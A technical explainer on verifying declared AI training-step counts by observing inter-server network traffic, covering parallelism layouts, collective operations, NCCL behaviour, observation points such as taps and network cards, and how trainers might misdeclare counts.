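# Checking Claimed Training-Step Counts from Network Traffic

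## What does an auditor check when counting training steps?

Counting training steps from network traffic is a proposed method for checking how much training an AI developer has done. Large models train on hundreds or thousands of processors in many servers, which exchange data repeatedly during training. An outsider who watches the connections between the servers can try to count the repetitions and compare the total with the developer's figure.

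Suppose a trainer (the organisation that runs the training) declares a run of 100,000 training steps and has a log with 100,000 entries. The auditor (the outside party that checks the declaration) wants to know whether the cluster stopped there or went on to 120,000. The log cannot settle this because the trainer wrote it. The auditor can collect evidence from traffic between the servers without relying on the trainer's records.

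### What happens in one step

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and a training step is a single update to those weights. In each step, the processors run some examples through the model (the forward pass), measure how wrong its outputs are, and work back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass). This produces the gradient, which has one number per weight. The optimizer, a fixed rule for turning gradients into corrections, then changes the weights.

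A training step is one update to the model's weights, and a batch is all the data that goes into that update. If the batch is too large to fit in memory, it is split into micro-batches, each of which a group of processors handles in one forward and backward pass. Gradient accumulation means adding up the gradients from successive micro-batches and updating the weights only after the last one.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run designed for auditing, sets out the arithmetic in pseudocode. Written as a formula, with *N* processors that each handle *a* micro-batches, the gradient for one step is

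$$g = \frac{1}{N a}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{a}\nabla \ell(b_{r,k})$$

where $b_{r,k}$ is the *k*-th micro-batch on processor *r* and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the error on it. With 64 processors and 8 micro-batches each, the cluster makes 512 forward and backward passes and updates the weights once. An auditor who mistook each processor's passes for steps would overstate the count eightfold.

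Trainers divide this work among processors in three main ways, and usually combine them.

- **Data parallelism** gives every processor (or group of processors) a copy of the model and different data. It is like several teachers who mark different papers from the same textbook and pool their tallies before anyone revises. In the sharded form, each processor stores only a part of the weights, gradients and optimizer data, and borrows the other parts when it needs them.
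- **Tensor parallelism** divides the arithmetic inside each layer, as when four people each work out a quarter of one large multiplication table.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different processors, like stations on an assembly line. Intermediate results (activations) travel forward along the line and gradients travel back.

Pipeline stages mostly send messages to their neighbours. The other two arrangements depend on collective operations, which are coordinated exchanges among a whole group of processors. If four processors each hold a list of four numbers, an all-reduce adds the lists position by position and gives every processor all four totals. A reduce-scatter does the same addition but leaves each processor with only one of the totals. An all-gather gives every processor a copy of the pieces held by all the others, without adding them.

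### The declared training record

The figure of 100,000 is part of the declared training record. "Declared" means self-reported, as it does in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, includes an early version of such a record. It would have the trainer keep a "training transcript" containing the run's settings (including its random seed), the sequence of training data, and copies of the weights saved during training. The record in Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) is more detailed. It covers the operations in every layer, the optimizer, how each batch is drawn from the dataset, the number format, the communication operations, and the parallel layout, including which processors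 form each group. The trainer also publishes the number of steps and can commit in advance to upper limits, for instance on steps or total arithmetic operations.

An auditor needs only part of this to count steps from traffic. The declared number of steps, the number of micro-batches per step, the rough shape of the model and the parallel layout are needed to work out how much communication one step produces. The auditor also needs dates and restarts to decide which stretch of traffic belongs to the run. The June 2026 design makes it difficult to check the count alone, because it keeps the detailed specification private, gives the auditor only a fingerprint of it, and relies on a cryptographic proof to connect the two. Without the proof, the trainer would have to disclose at least the layout and the number of micro-batches per step, or the auditor would have to infer them from the traffic.

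### Declaring too few steps, or too many

A trainer can misstate its step count in either direction. It might under-declare, running 120,000 steps and reporting 100,000, to make its training run look smaller, perhaps to stay below a legal threshold on training compute. Over-declaring means claiming steps that nobody ran. A company that sells training as a service could run 80,000 steps and bill for 100,000, and a developer could inflate its count to account for processor time that it spent on something else.

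*ReplayAudit* (2026) contains a small staged example of the second kind. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods in the run: a false error figure at step 19, a false update size at step 35, and a claimed optimizer update at step 51 that never took place. The record covered 100 steps, but the weights changed at most 99 times. Checks aimed directly at steps 19 and 51 rejected both, but they worked by rerunning those steps. Network traffic might well have looked normal at step 51, because processors in a distributed run can exchange gradients as usual and then not apply them.

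The count is better at catching trainers who declare too few steps than those who declare too many. Hidden steps add traffic, and a trainer whose model is spread over many servers cannot easily avoid sending it. A trainer who wants to inflate the count can send meaningless data with the timing of real training steps, though this uses some network time. If the auditor's coverage was complete, an observed count well below the declared one is still strong evidence of over-declaration. A match between the two counts is much weaker evidence that the training took place.

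Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones. Counting steps can reveal 20,000 extra steps on a monitored cluster, but not the existence of a second cluster unknown to the auditor, however good the equipment on the first.

### The argument from June 2026

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for counting steps this way in only a few sentences of their paper's appendices. Their main subject is a much larger system that would combine a training specification fixed in advance, observation of the network, and cryptographic proofs about selected pieces of the computation. They consider a trainer who has promised to stay under a compute ceiling but intends to exceed it, which the trainer could do by using a bigger model than declared, more data, or more steps. To catch a bigger model or extra data, the system relies mainly on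 making the trainer reveal chosen weights or inputs and show that they match fingerprints published earlier, while extra steps call for a simpler check.

1. During the run the trainer publishes a chain of fingerprints with one entry for each declared step. The length of the chain is the declared count.
2. The model is so divided that servers must communicate in every step.
3. A device on the links between servers records the collective operations from the beginning of the run to the end.
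4. The auditor derives the number of steps from those operations and compares it with the length of the chain.

If the chain has 100,000 entries and the traffic shows 120,000 steps, the trainer ran 20,000 undeclared steps. The authors call this check "a single integer comparison" and say it requires no cryptographic proof. They estimate that checking a compute ceiling with one initial proof, a handful of data checks and the count would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for hundreds of random challenges against a trainer who might cheat on anything.

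Counting training steps from network traffic is appealing because it relies on a physical requirement. A trainer can write any number in a log, but servers that hold different parts of a model or batch must exchange data to train one model together. An auditor can infer a step count from this traffic only if several conditions hold.

Counting steps from network traffic requires that servers communicate at every step. The paper names three arrangements that meet this condition: sharded data parallelism, tensor parallelism that extends across servers, and pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism usually stays inside a server, on direct links between its processors, which the proposed observing devices cannot monitor. The devices therefore could not count steps for a small model that trains entirely within one server.

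The observation also has to be continuous and complete. If the device is offline for a day, the auditor has no count for that day. The design assumes that the auditor controls an observation point on every link between servers. The design also covers only dense pre-training, the initial training of a model in which every weight is used to process every piece of text. The authors leave three common cases to later work: mixture-of-experts models (which send each piece of text through only some of their parts), reinforcement learning after pre-training, and runs across several data centres.

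The auditor also needs to know how many collective operations each step produces. The paper says that the observed number of operations "matches the actual step count", but a step normally produces many of them, and the passage gives no conversion factor. In the paper's worked example, a two-layer model runs as a pipeline on two servers, and each step sends two messages, an activation forward and a gradient back. A run of 100,000 steps therefore produces 200,000 messages. If the trainer instead divides each batch into four micro-batches and sends them through the pipeline one after another, each step produces eight messages, and 200,000 messages correspond to only 25,000 steps. The auditor therefore has to infer the step count from the traffic before comparing it with the claimed count.

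Nobody has yet shown that the count works as an audit. The paper presents a design, and its comparison with earlier systems lists the new system's values as "not yet measured". The reported experiments cover a different part of the system. They test whether training can be repeated bit for bit and how much that slows it down (1.6–8.2% on eight processors). The authors expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a Manifund funding request by one of the three, describes protocols for bounding training compute as still to be designed. It lists the most likely failure as finding only robust protocols with too much overhead or low-overhead ones that are open to attack. That warning concerns zero-knowledge proofs, whose overhead the count avoids at the expense of not establishing what they would.

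### What "without cryptographic proofs" means

An audit without cryptographic proofs can still use hash functions and digital signatures to protect the declared record and the auditor's own measurements against later rewriting. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the fingerprint. A digital signature shows who issued a record.

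Signing and publishing a log does not show that it is true. A trainer that signs and publishes a log of 100,000 steps cannot later claim the log had 90,000 entries, but the cluster may still have run 120,000 steps. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, the provider first publishes hashes of its evidence. A random draw that the provider could not have predicted then selects stretches of the run, and a committee repeats them to see whether the results agree. The hashes stop the provider from adjusting its evidence after the draw, and the repetition provides assurance about the computation itself.

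A cryptographic proof would replace that repetition. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done as stated, and anyone can check it without redoing the work. Producing one takes a lot of computing because the prover has to translate ordinary processor arithmetic into a form suited to proofs and account for a vast number of intermediate values. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites two to four minutes for one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For one full training step of a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about seven hours on 1,024 processors, even though their method checks only a sample of the arithmetic.

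Other designers also choose how to collect evidence separately from how to evaluate it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, uses network taps (devices that copy passing traffic to an observer) as the default way to collect evidence. Its provisional first choice for evaluating that evidence is a set of isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs (which also keep the trainer's data secret) as a fallback if they mature.

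### What the comparison leaves open

An auditor could count individual messages, which are easy to define, but their number depends on settings the trainer controls, as the pipeline example shows. A pattern that recurs once per weight update would be a better unit to count, if the traffic contains one the auditor can recognise.

Where an auditor measures network traffic affects both what the measurements cover and whether the auditor can trust them. A device on one cable may detect a training run's repeating traffic pattern but miss work on servers that do not use that cable. If the trainer owns the measuring equipment, the auditor must still rely on the trainer's word.

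An auditor's count can differ from the claimed count even when nothing is being hidden. An auditor who misses one step in a thousand will count 100 too few on a run of 100,000, and one who mistakes other traffic for training will count too many. Crashes can also create a gap, because the cluster goes back to its last saved weights and repeats the steps since then. The auditor needs to know how large a gap these causes can explain before treating it as a sign of concealment.

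A matching step count does not prove that the claimed training run took place. Two runs of 100,000 steps can differ in batch size, data and the model they produce, and the trainer may have sent some of the traffic only to reach the claimed count. Verifying from the data exchanged between chips that a cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems.

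## What does one training step send over the network?

One step of a large training run produces thousands of exchanges between processors, and most of them repeat for every layer or micro-batch. The exchange that combines the gradients can happen just once per step, though training software usually splits it into pieces. To count steps from traffic, an auditor therefore needs to know how many exchanges of each kind one step produces.

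*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language-model training, distinguishes payload from traffic. The payload is the data that one part of the computation has to pass to another. For activations, its size is the number of sequences, times their length, times the model's hidden size, times the bytes per number. The hidden size is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, or piece of text. For gradients, the payload size is the number of weights times the bytes per gradient. The traffic a payload causes depends on how the trainer divided the work and how the communication software moves the data.

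### An example with 512 processors

Suppose a trainer declares 100,000 steps for a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. The cluster has 512 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), with eight in each of its 64 servers.

The eight GPUs in each server use tensor parallelism. The pipeline has four stages of 20 layers, with each stage on its own server, so four servers hold one copy of the model. The cluster holds 16 data-parallel copies. In each step, every copy processes 32 micro-batches of one 4,096-token sequence each.

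Each GPU holds one thirty-second of the model, about 2.19 billion weights, and communicates with three sets of partners:

- the seven other GPUs in its server (its tensor group);
- the matching GPUs in the servers that hold the previous and next layers;
- the 15 GPUs that hold the same weights in the other copies (its data-parallel group).

The cluster therefore has 64 tensor groups and 32 data-parallel groups. The numbers are invented, but the layout follows NVIDIA's Megatron-LM training software, as it does in most of the studies below.

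### The forward and backward passes

A step starts when the first server of each copy receives a micro-batch, and the first traffic is tensor-parallel. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block relates the tokens of a sequence to one another, and the MLP block multiplies the result by two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function in between. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains how Megatron splits the MLP block across GPUs. Megatron splits the first matrix by columns, so each GPU can compute its own columns and apply the nonlinear function without waiting for the others. It splits the second matrix by rows to match. Each GPU then has a partial sum of the block's output, and one all-reduce adds the partial sums. The attention block also needs one all-reduce, for similar reasons.

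That makes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass. The backward pass needs two more, for a total of four. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same total. In the example, a server holds 20 layers, so one micro-batch causes 40 all-reduces in the forward pass and 40 in the backward pass. With 32 micro-batches, each tensor group performs 2,560 all-reduces per step. Each has a payload of 4,096 × 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 67 MB.

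Two common settings change this count. Sequence parallelism, a variant that saves memory, replaces each all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. This moves about the same amount of data but roughly doubles the number of collectives. Full recomputation saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. This repeats the forward pass and its all-reduces, so the count per layer can rise from four to six.

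When a server finishes its 20 layers, each of its GPUs sends a pipeline message to its counterpart in the next server. The counterpart sends back a message of the same size in the backward pass. Each micro-batch therefore takes two messages, and each pair of GPUs exchanges 64 messages over the 32 micro-batches in a step.

*Breaking the Duplex Barrier* (2026), a paper on scheduling optical switches for training clusters, gives a formula for the size of these messages. With sequence parallelism, the eight GPUs of a server together send one 16-bit number per token per unit of hidden size. In the example, that is 67 MB, or 8.4 MB per GPU. A GPU in one of the two middle stages sends 64 such messages per step, about 0.54 GB. GPUs in the first and last stages send half as much because they have a neighbour on only one side.

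The first server passes on its first micro-batch and begins the second while later servers are still working on the first, so the pipeline gradually fills, runs with all four stages busy, and then drains. According to *HyGra* (2026), a paper on simulating training networks, bandwidth settles at a steady level once every stage is busy.

Some trainers use an interleaved schedule to reduce idle time while the pipeline fills and drains. Each server then holds several separate groups of layers, and a micro-batch passes through the line of servers more than once. With two groups of ten layers per server, neighbouring GPUs would exchange 128 messages per step instead of 64, and the last server would also send messages to the first.

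### Combining the gradients

With plain data parallelism, the 16 copies usually don't need to communicate during the first 31 micro-batches. Each GPU accumulates its own gradients, and the copies combine the totals during and after the last backward pass.

Training software usually sends the gradients in groups called buckets. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the software can send a full bucket while the GPU is still computing gradients for earlier layers. In the example, each GPU's gradients fill 20 buckets of about 219 MB. Every data-parallel group therefore performs 20 all-reduces per step, or 2 million over 100,000 steps.

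A common way to carry out an all-reduce is to arrange the GPUs in a ring, where each one sends only to the next. Suppose four GPUs each cut their gradients into four pieces. In the first round, each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values to it. After three rounds, each GPU has one piece that contains the contributions of all four. Three more rounds pass the finished pieces around until every GPU has them all. Each GPU has then sent six pieces, each a quarter of the gradients, or 1.5 times the gradient size. For *n* GPUs with gradients of size *G*, the amount each one sends is

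$$V = \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,G$$

In the example, *G* is 2.19 billion gradients of two bytes, or 4.375 GB, and *n* is 16. Each GPU sends 1.875 × 4.375 GB, or about 8.2 GB, of gradients per step. In a tensor group of eight, the factor is 1.75, so each GPU sends 117 MB per all-reduce and about 301 GB per step for tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism therefore produces about 97% of the traffic, and its traffic stays inside servers, where an auditor may be unable to observe it.

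The number of buckets is a software setting, and the figure of 20 is not the default. *Breaking the Duplex Barrier* gives Megatron's default target as 40 million gradients per bucket, or one million times the number of data-parallel copies if that is larger. Each GPU would need about 55 buckets with 16 copies, where the target is 40 million, and about 18 with 128 copies, where the target is 128 million. A trainer who adds servers can therefore change the number of all-reduces per step without changing the bucket setting.

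Sending gradients as 32-bit numbers would double the volume in the example from 8.2 GB to 16.4 GB. If the network switches add the gradients together, the volume can fall to 4.4 GB, because each GPU then needs to send its gradients only about once. The number of buckets doesn't change the volume, since 20 large buckets and 55 small ones carry the same total.

Sharded data parallelism replaces the all-reduces with other collectives. The version that shards the least divides only the optimizer's data among the GPUs. A reduce-scatter gives each GPU the summed gradients for its share of the weights, the GPU updates that share, and an all-gather distributes the new weights. The volume is the same as for an all-reduce if the weights and gradients have the same precision. But each bucket now needs two collectives, so the example's count would be 40 per step.

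In the fully sharded form, the GPUs also divide the weights, so they have to gather a layer's weights before its forward pass. To save memory, they usually then discard the weights they gathered from other GPUs and gather them again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then sums the layer's gradients and leaves each GPU with its own share. This makes three collectives per layer and micro-batch, and each GPU sends (*n* − 1)/*n* times the layer's size in each one.

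Suppose the trainer ran the same model without a pipeline, with tensor groups of eight and 64 fully sharded GPUs in each data-parallel group. Eight micro-batches per GPU would keep the total batch the same. Each data-parallel group would then perform 1,280 all-gathers of weights per step, two for each of the 80 layers in each micro-batch. If it summed the gradients after every micro-batch, it would also perform 640 reduce-scatters, for a total of 1,920 collectives per weight update, and each GPU would send about 413 GB. If it waited until the last micro-batch, which takes more memory, it would perform 80 reduce-scatters, for a total of 1,360 collectives, and each GPU would send about 293 GB. In the original layout, each GPU sends 8.2 GB for the gradients.

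### From exchanges to steps

All the counts in the table grow in proportion to the number of steps. They respond differently to micro-batches and layers.

| Exchange | Number per step | With more micro-batches | With more layers | Example, per step | Example, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel all-reduces in one group | one per bucket | no change | more, if the added weights fill more buckets | 20 | 2 million |
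| Fully sharded collectives in one group | up to 3 × layers × micro-batches | more | more | not used | not used |
| Tensor all-reduces in one group | 4 × layers per stage × micro-batches | more | more | 2,560 | 256 million |
| Pipeline messages between two neighbouring GPUs | 2 × micro-batches | more | no change | 64 | 6.4 million |

These figures cover one group or one pair of GPUs. The whole cluster performs 640 data-parallel all-reduces, 163,840 tensor all-reduces and 24,576 pipeline transfers per step, or about 189,000 exchanges in total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on a match between collectives and steps, which therefore holds only after the auditor chooses which exchanges to count and divides the count by the number of those exchanges per step.

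With *k* buckets, *m* micro-batches, *L* layers and *p* pipeline stages, the number of steps *S* follows from any of three counts:

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{k} = \frac{C_{\text{pipeline}}}{2m} = \frac{C_{\text{tensor}}}{4mL/p}$$

Here $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{tensor}}$ are the numbers of all-reduces in one group, and $C_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the number of messages between two neighbouring GPUs. In the example, 2 million divided by 20 and 6.4 million divided by 64 both give 100,000.

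An auditor who counts all-reduces perfectly will still get the wrong number of steps if the multiplier is wrong. For example, an auditor who saw 2 million all-reduces and assumed Megatron's default of 55 buckets would conclude that the trainer had run only about 36,000 steps. Published descriptions of models are unlikely to provide the right multiplier. Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports on leading models often omit the parallel layout, processor placement and network structure, or describe them inconsistently. The auditor therefore has to work out the multiplier from the declared training record and the traffic itself.

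Taking the multiplier from the record lets the trainer cheat. Suppose the trainer ran 125,000 steps, producing 2.5 million all-reduces in each data-parallel group and 8 million messages between neighbouring pipeline GPUs. If the trainer declared 25 buckets and 40 micro-batches instead of the true 20 and 32, both totals would fit a run of 100,000 steps.

The order of the traffic would still contradict the record, because a gradient exchange would follow every 64 pipeline messages, not every 80 as the record implies. Each GPU would also send about 1,025 TB of gradient traffic over the run, but 100,000 steps of the declared model would produce only 820 TB. The trainer could try to explain the extra volume by declaring a larger model or more precise gradients, but a larger model would normally change the pipeline messages too. An auditor is therefore better off comparing counts, sizes and order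 together than relying on one total.

### One collective produces many transfers

The counts so far treat an all-reduce as a single event. The training program makes one call to a communication library for it, but an observer on the cable sees many smaller transfers.

On NVIDIA hardware, the library is usually NCCL (the NVIDIA Collective Communication Library). *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen et al., 2025) traces how version 2.19.1 handles a call. The library first divides the data among several channels, which work in parallel and can send it through different network cards. Each channel then passes its share through a buffer. In the mode for large messages, the buffer holds 4 MiB in eight slots of 512 KiB, so the channel fills and empties it many times.

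In the example, with 16 GPUs in a ring, each pass through the buffer takes 31 stages, and each GPU sends data in all but the last. A GPU sends 410 MB for one bucket. If every transfer fills one slot, that is about 780 transfers for the bucket's all-reduce and 15,600 for one step. The network then splits the bucket's transfers into about 100,000 packets of 4,096 bytes each.

By default, the library alternates transfers between two logical channels for each remote GPU and network card, and each channel has its own connections. Small control messages travel in the opposite direction to signal that the receiver has space. A count of connections or transfers at this level therefore depends on the library's settings as much as on the training.

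NCCL can also arrange the GPUs as a tree, in which each GPU exchanges data with its parent and children. Partial sums travel up to the root, and the result comes back down. NCCL uses two trees at once so that GPUs at the edge of one do more work in the other. According to the formulas Kundu and colleagues use, rings and double trees take the same time to move the data itself, but the delay from passing it between GPUs grows more slowly in a tree as GPUs are added. With 16 GPUs, a ring has 30 such delays and a double tree has 8.

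NCCL chooses between the ring and tree algorithms for each operation, partly by message size, so two all-reduces in the same step could involve different pairs of GPUs. It can also bundle several calls into a single launch, and newer versions add more algorithms. A software update during a run could change the number of transfers per step even though the training stayed the same.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need to match the bytes on the cable with the trainer's published fingerprints, and they treat this as one of the main unsolved problems of their design. The order of the bytes depends on library settings that NVIDIA does not document as a stable format, and many of the transfers in a ring carry partial sums that do not match any part of the final gradient. As remedies, they propose a modified version of NCCL, an added software layer that writes a standard copy of each message, and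 an official mode supported by the vendor. Counting steps is easier because the auditor only has to recognise which transfers belong to the same collective, or to the same round of gradient exchange, and does not need to know what each transfer contains.

### What measurements of real runs show

Li and colleagues tested how well a known layout predicts traffic. They trained GPT-style models with 39 to 145 billion weights and calculated the volume of tensor, pipeline and data-parallel traffic in one step. The measured volumes closely matched the calculated ones. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the total, compared with 97% in the 512-GPU example. The share depends on how much data each copy of the model processes per step, because tensor traffic recurs for every micro-batch and the gradient exchange does not.

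They also recorded what a single GPU sent during one step of the largest model. Its traffic came in bursts, with pauses for computation. These bursts formed two blocks per micro-batch, one forward and one backward, and each block contained several tensor exchanges and one pipeline exchange. In the example, 64 blocks per step with 40 tensor all-reduces each would give the same total of 2,560.

The table omits a smaller exchange, in which the first and last pipeline stages of these GPT models combined their gradients for the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. Li and colleagues left it out of their volume comparison because it was negligible, but an auditor would have to count it. It would add at least one collective per step between those stages.

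These measurements are good evidence that the arithmetic works when the layout is known. The researchers configured the runs themselves, so the results do not show that an outsider could work out the layout.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial training platform whose operator can see the network but not the customers' settings, which is closer to an auditor's position. It describes a step as a series of pipeline messages for successive micro-batches, followed by a gradient exchange. Pipeline messages between two GPUs had a consistent size, while data-parallel exchanges usually appeared as several flows of different sizes.

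They checked this on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, whose layouts they knew. A simple test classed a pair of GPUs as pipeline neighbours if a typical step contained only one size of flow, and as data-parallel partners otherwise. With one minute of traffic, it was right for 96% of pairs, and all the errors were data-parallel pairs classed as pipeline pairs. A further correction removed these errors. Flow size is useful but not sufficient on its own, since equal-sized buckets could make all of a data-parallel pair's flows the same size.

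In the platform's measurements, data-parallel flows typically averaged 100 to 180 gigabits per second. At those rates, the 8.2 GB gradient exchange in the example would take about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, or longer if the GPUs sent the data in pieces while they were still computing.

Traffic patterns also repeat within a training step, so repetition alone does not identify a step. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines a trace from a real run of an 18-billion-weight model on 256 GPUs. It reports 65,870 cases in which flows competed for the same links, but only 1,488 distinct patterns. The paper attributes the repetition to training software that calls the same collectives many times within one step. A program that searched the traffic for the shortest repeating pattern would probably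 find a micro-batch or a layer instead of a full step.

Traffic from mixture-of-experts models is less predictable. Li and colleagues found that each layer with experts needs four all-to-all exchanges per batch of data, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In each exchange, every GPU in a group can send different data to every other. The amount each pair exchanges depends on the text, so an auditor could not calculate it in advance. The auditor could still calculate the number of exchanges from the layout, and the last three in each layer repeat the pattern of the first or reverse it.

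Large runs can also combine more kinds of parallelism than the example does. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites the layout for the final stage of pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-weight model. That stage used 16,384 GPUs, with tensor groups of 8, 16 pipeline stages and 8 data-parallel copies. It also used context parallelism, which splits long sequences among 16 groups of GPUs and makes them exchange attention data in both passes. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion weights, somewhat more than in the 512-GPU example, and would have sent about 12.6 GB per step with plain all-reduces and 16-bit gradients.

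Meta used that layout to train on sequences of 131,000 tokens in the final stage. Changing the sequence length or the parallel layout partway through a run may also change the number of exchanges per step. The auditor would then need a separate multiplier for each stage and the dates when the layout changed.

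## Where can an auditor watch the traffic?

An auditor can collect evidence of training traffic at several places, from the communication software on each server to the cables that leave the building. Records made close to the GPUs are the most detailed, but the trainer controls them. The auditor can own equipment farther from the GPUs, but much of the traffic never reaches it.

| Observation point | What it records | Who controls it | What it misses | What the auditor has to trust |
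|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication-library logs | each collective call, with its type and size | the trainer | calls made with logging off | the trainer's software and files |
| Network-card counters | total bytes and packets per port | the trainer | individual transfers, their destinations, traffic inside the server | the server's operating system and the card's firmware |
| Programmable network cards with signed firmware | transfers and fingerprints of their content | the trainer owns the card, but can't freely change its firmware | traffic inside the server or through other cards | the card's maker, firmware and keys |
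| Switch mirroring | copies of packets from chosen ports | whoever runs the switch, usually the trainer | traffic that bypasses the switch, copies the switch drops | the switch's settings and firmware |
| Optical taps between servers | all traffic on the cable | the auditor | copper links and untapped cables | the physical security of taps and cables |
| Taps on outside links | all traffic into and out of the data centre | the auditor, with checks by the trainer | exchanges that stay in the building | the physical security of the building |

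### Records from the trainer's own systems

The most convenient evidence is a log from NCCL, the library that carries out the collectives. NCCL can write a line for each call, with the operation, the number of values and the size of the group. In the 512-GPU example, the auditor could count the 20 gradient all-reduces per step directly. The log would also list the 2,560 tensor all-reduces inside each server, which no device on the network captures. But the log is stored on the trainer's servers, so a trainer willing to remove 20,000 steps from a training log can also remove the matching calls from this one.

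Network cards keep a running count of the bytes and packets that pass through each port. Software that read these counts many times a second would show a jump at each gradient exchange, but not which servers took part. Reading them once a minute would show little more than the volume of traffic. Either way, the auditor gets the counts through the trainer's operating system.

Switches can copy packets from chosen ports to a monitoring port. If eight 400-gigabit ports run at full speed, the copies need 3,200 gigabits per second, and a slower monitoring port will drop some of them. Many switches can export flow records instead, which take up far less space, but some switches build them from only a sample of the packets.

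To hide steps, a trainer would have to change the library logs, card counters and switch records so that they still agreed. That makes cheating harder, but the evidence isn't independent while one organisation controls all three. The evidence would be stronger if a cloud company ran the network and the trainer only rented the servers. LLMPrism, the system Jiang and colleagues tested, uses flow data from a platform operator in this position. The auditor would then depend on the cloud company, which may not want to expose a large customer.

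### The two observers in the June 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two kinds of device for the links between servers. Both compute fingerprints of the passing data.

The stronger option, Tier 1, is a passive tap that the auditor owns and installs on the cable. The auditor has to trust only that nobody has opened the tap or run a cable around it, and doesn't have to trust any of the trainer's computers.

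Tier 2 is a programmable network card in the trainer's server. The card has its own processor, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up. The card then signs its reports with its own key. Trainers could use this option on existing clusters, but it gives weaker protection against tampering with the firmware or the supply chain. The paper therefore recommends Tier 2 for early adopters and Tier 1 for any regime that has to withstand well-resourced adversaries. No procedure exists yet for streaming the card's reports and replacing or revoking its keys.

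Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They cite, among other examples, 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware-based trust. That count concerns processors, but signed firmware on a network card depends on similar mechanisms.

Current cards may also be too slow to fingerprint all the traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card can fingerprint only about 10 GB (80 gigabits) per second, because it lacks the previous model's hashing hardware. A 400-gigabit link can carry five times as much, and even the typical data-parallel flows that Jiang and colleagues measured would exceed the card's rate.

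Commercial taps already exist for Tier 1. The open problem is to build a tap that can fingerprint more than 400 gigabits per second and has a public design, formally verified circuits and a tamper-evident case. Speed alone should not be the obstacle, according to Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated in April 2026). It estimates that reading packet headers and hashing 400 gigabits per second would use less than a quarter of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000. The German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable devices to record trading traffic with precise times, which is good evidence that the hardware can keep up. But the exchange runs its own network, while an auditor's tap would sit in a building that the trainer controls.

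### Flow records and content

To count steps, an auditor needs only flow records, which give the source, destination, start time, duration and size of each transfer. In the 512-GPU example, one step produces about 35,000 transfers between servers, if each GPU's part in a gradient all-reduce counts as one transfer. At 50 bytes each, the records take up 1.7 MB per step and 174 GB for 100,000 steps. The transfers themselves carry about 4.4 TB per step, or 440,000 TB for the run.

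Storing all the content would be impractical. Baker and colleagues point out that a tap on a connection carrying 100 GB per second would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. They also warn that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the trainer shares the key. This matters less for counting steps, because encryption leaves the timing and approximate size of each transfer visible.

Checking that a transfer contained the declared gradient is much harder. The auditor needs the content or a fingerprint of it, and the trainer must be able to reproduce the same bytes exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested all-reduces of 32 to 1,024 MB between two servers, and repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results at every size.

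The auditor also needs a stable mapping from each tensor (an array of numbers such as a gradient) to its position in the bytes on the cable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Besides NCCL's changeable format, they point to the packets' sequence numbers and checksums, which a rerun would not reproduce, so the tap has to remove them before it computes the fingerprint. The mapping also depends on software on the trainer's servers, which decides at the start which connection will carry which data. One proposed check has the tap publish its own list of connections, so that the auditor can reject a run if that list differs from the trainer's.

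Cankaya suggests that trainers label each transfer with the job, type of data, layer and training step. An auditor could then match each transfer to its part of the declared computation without a search. The labels would also make steps easy to count, but the trainer writes them, so the auditor would still have to check them against the timing and size of the transfers.

### Traffic that stays inside a server or rack

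Neither proposed device captures the tensor-parallel traffic inside a server, which usually travels over NVIDIA's NVLink. In the 512-GPU example, the auditor can still count steps from the gradient exchanges between servers.

In newer systems, the fast connections reach well beyond one server. The sizes below are from Cankaya's note and were current in April 2026.

| System | Processors joined by the fast interconnect | Where traffic can stay hidden |
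|---|---|---|
| Standard NVIDIA server | 8 | inside the server |
| NVIDIA NVL72 | 72 | inside the rack |
| NVIDIA NVL576 (planned) | 576 | inside the rack |
| Google TPU pod | more than 9,000 | inside the pod |

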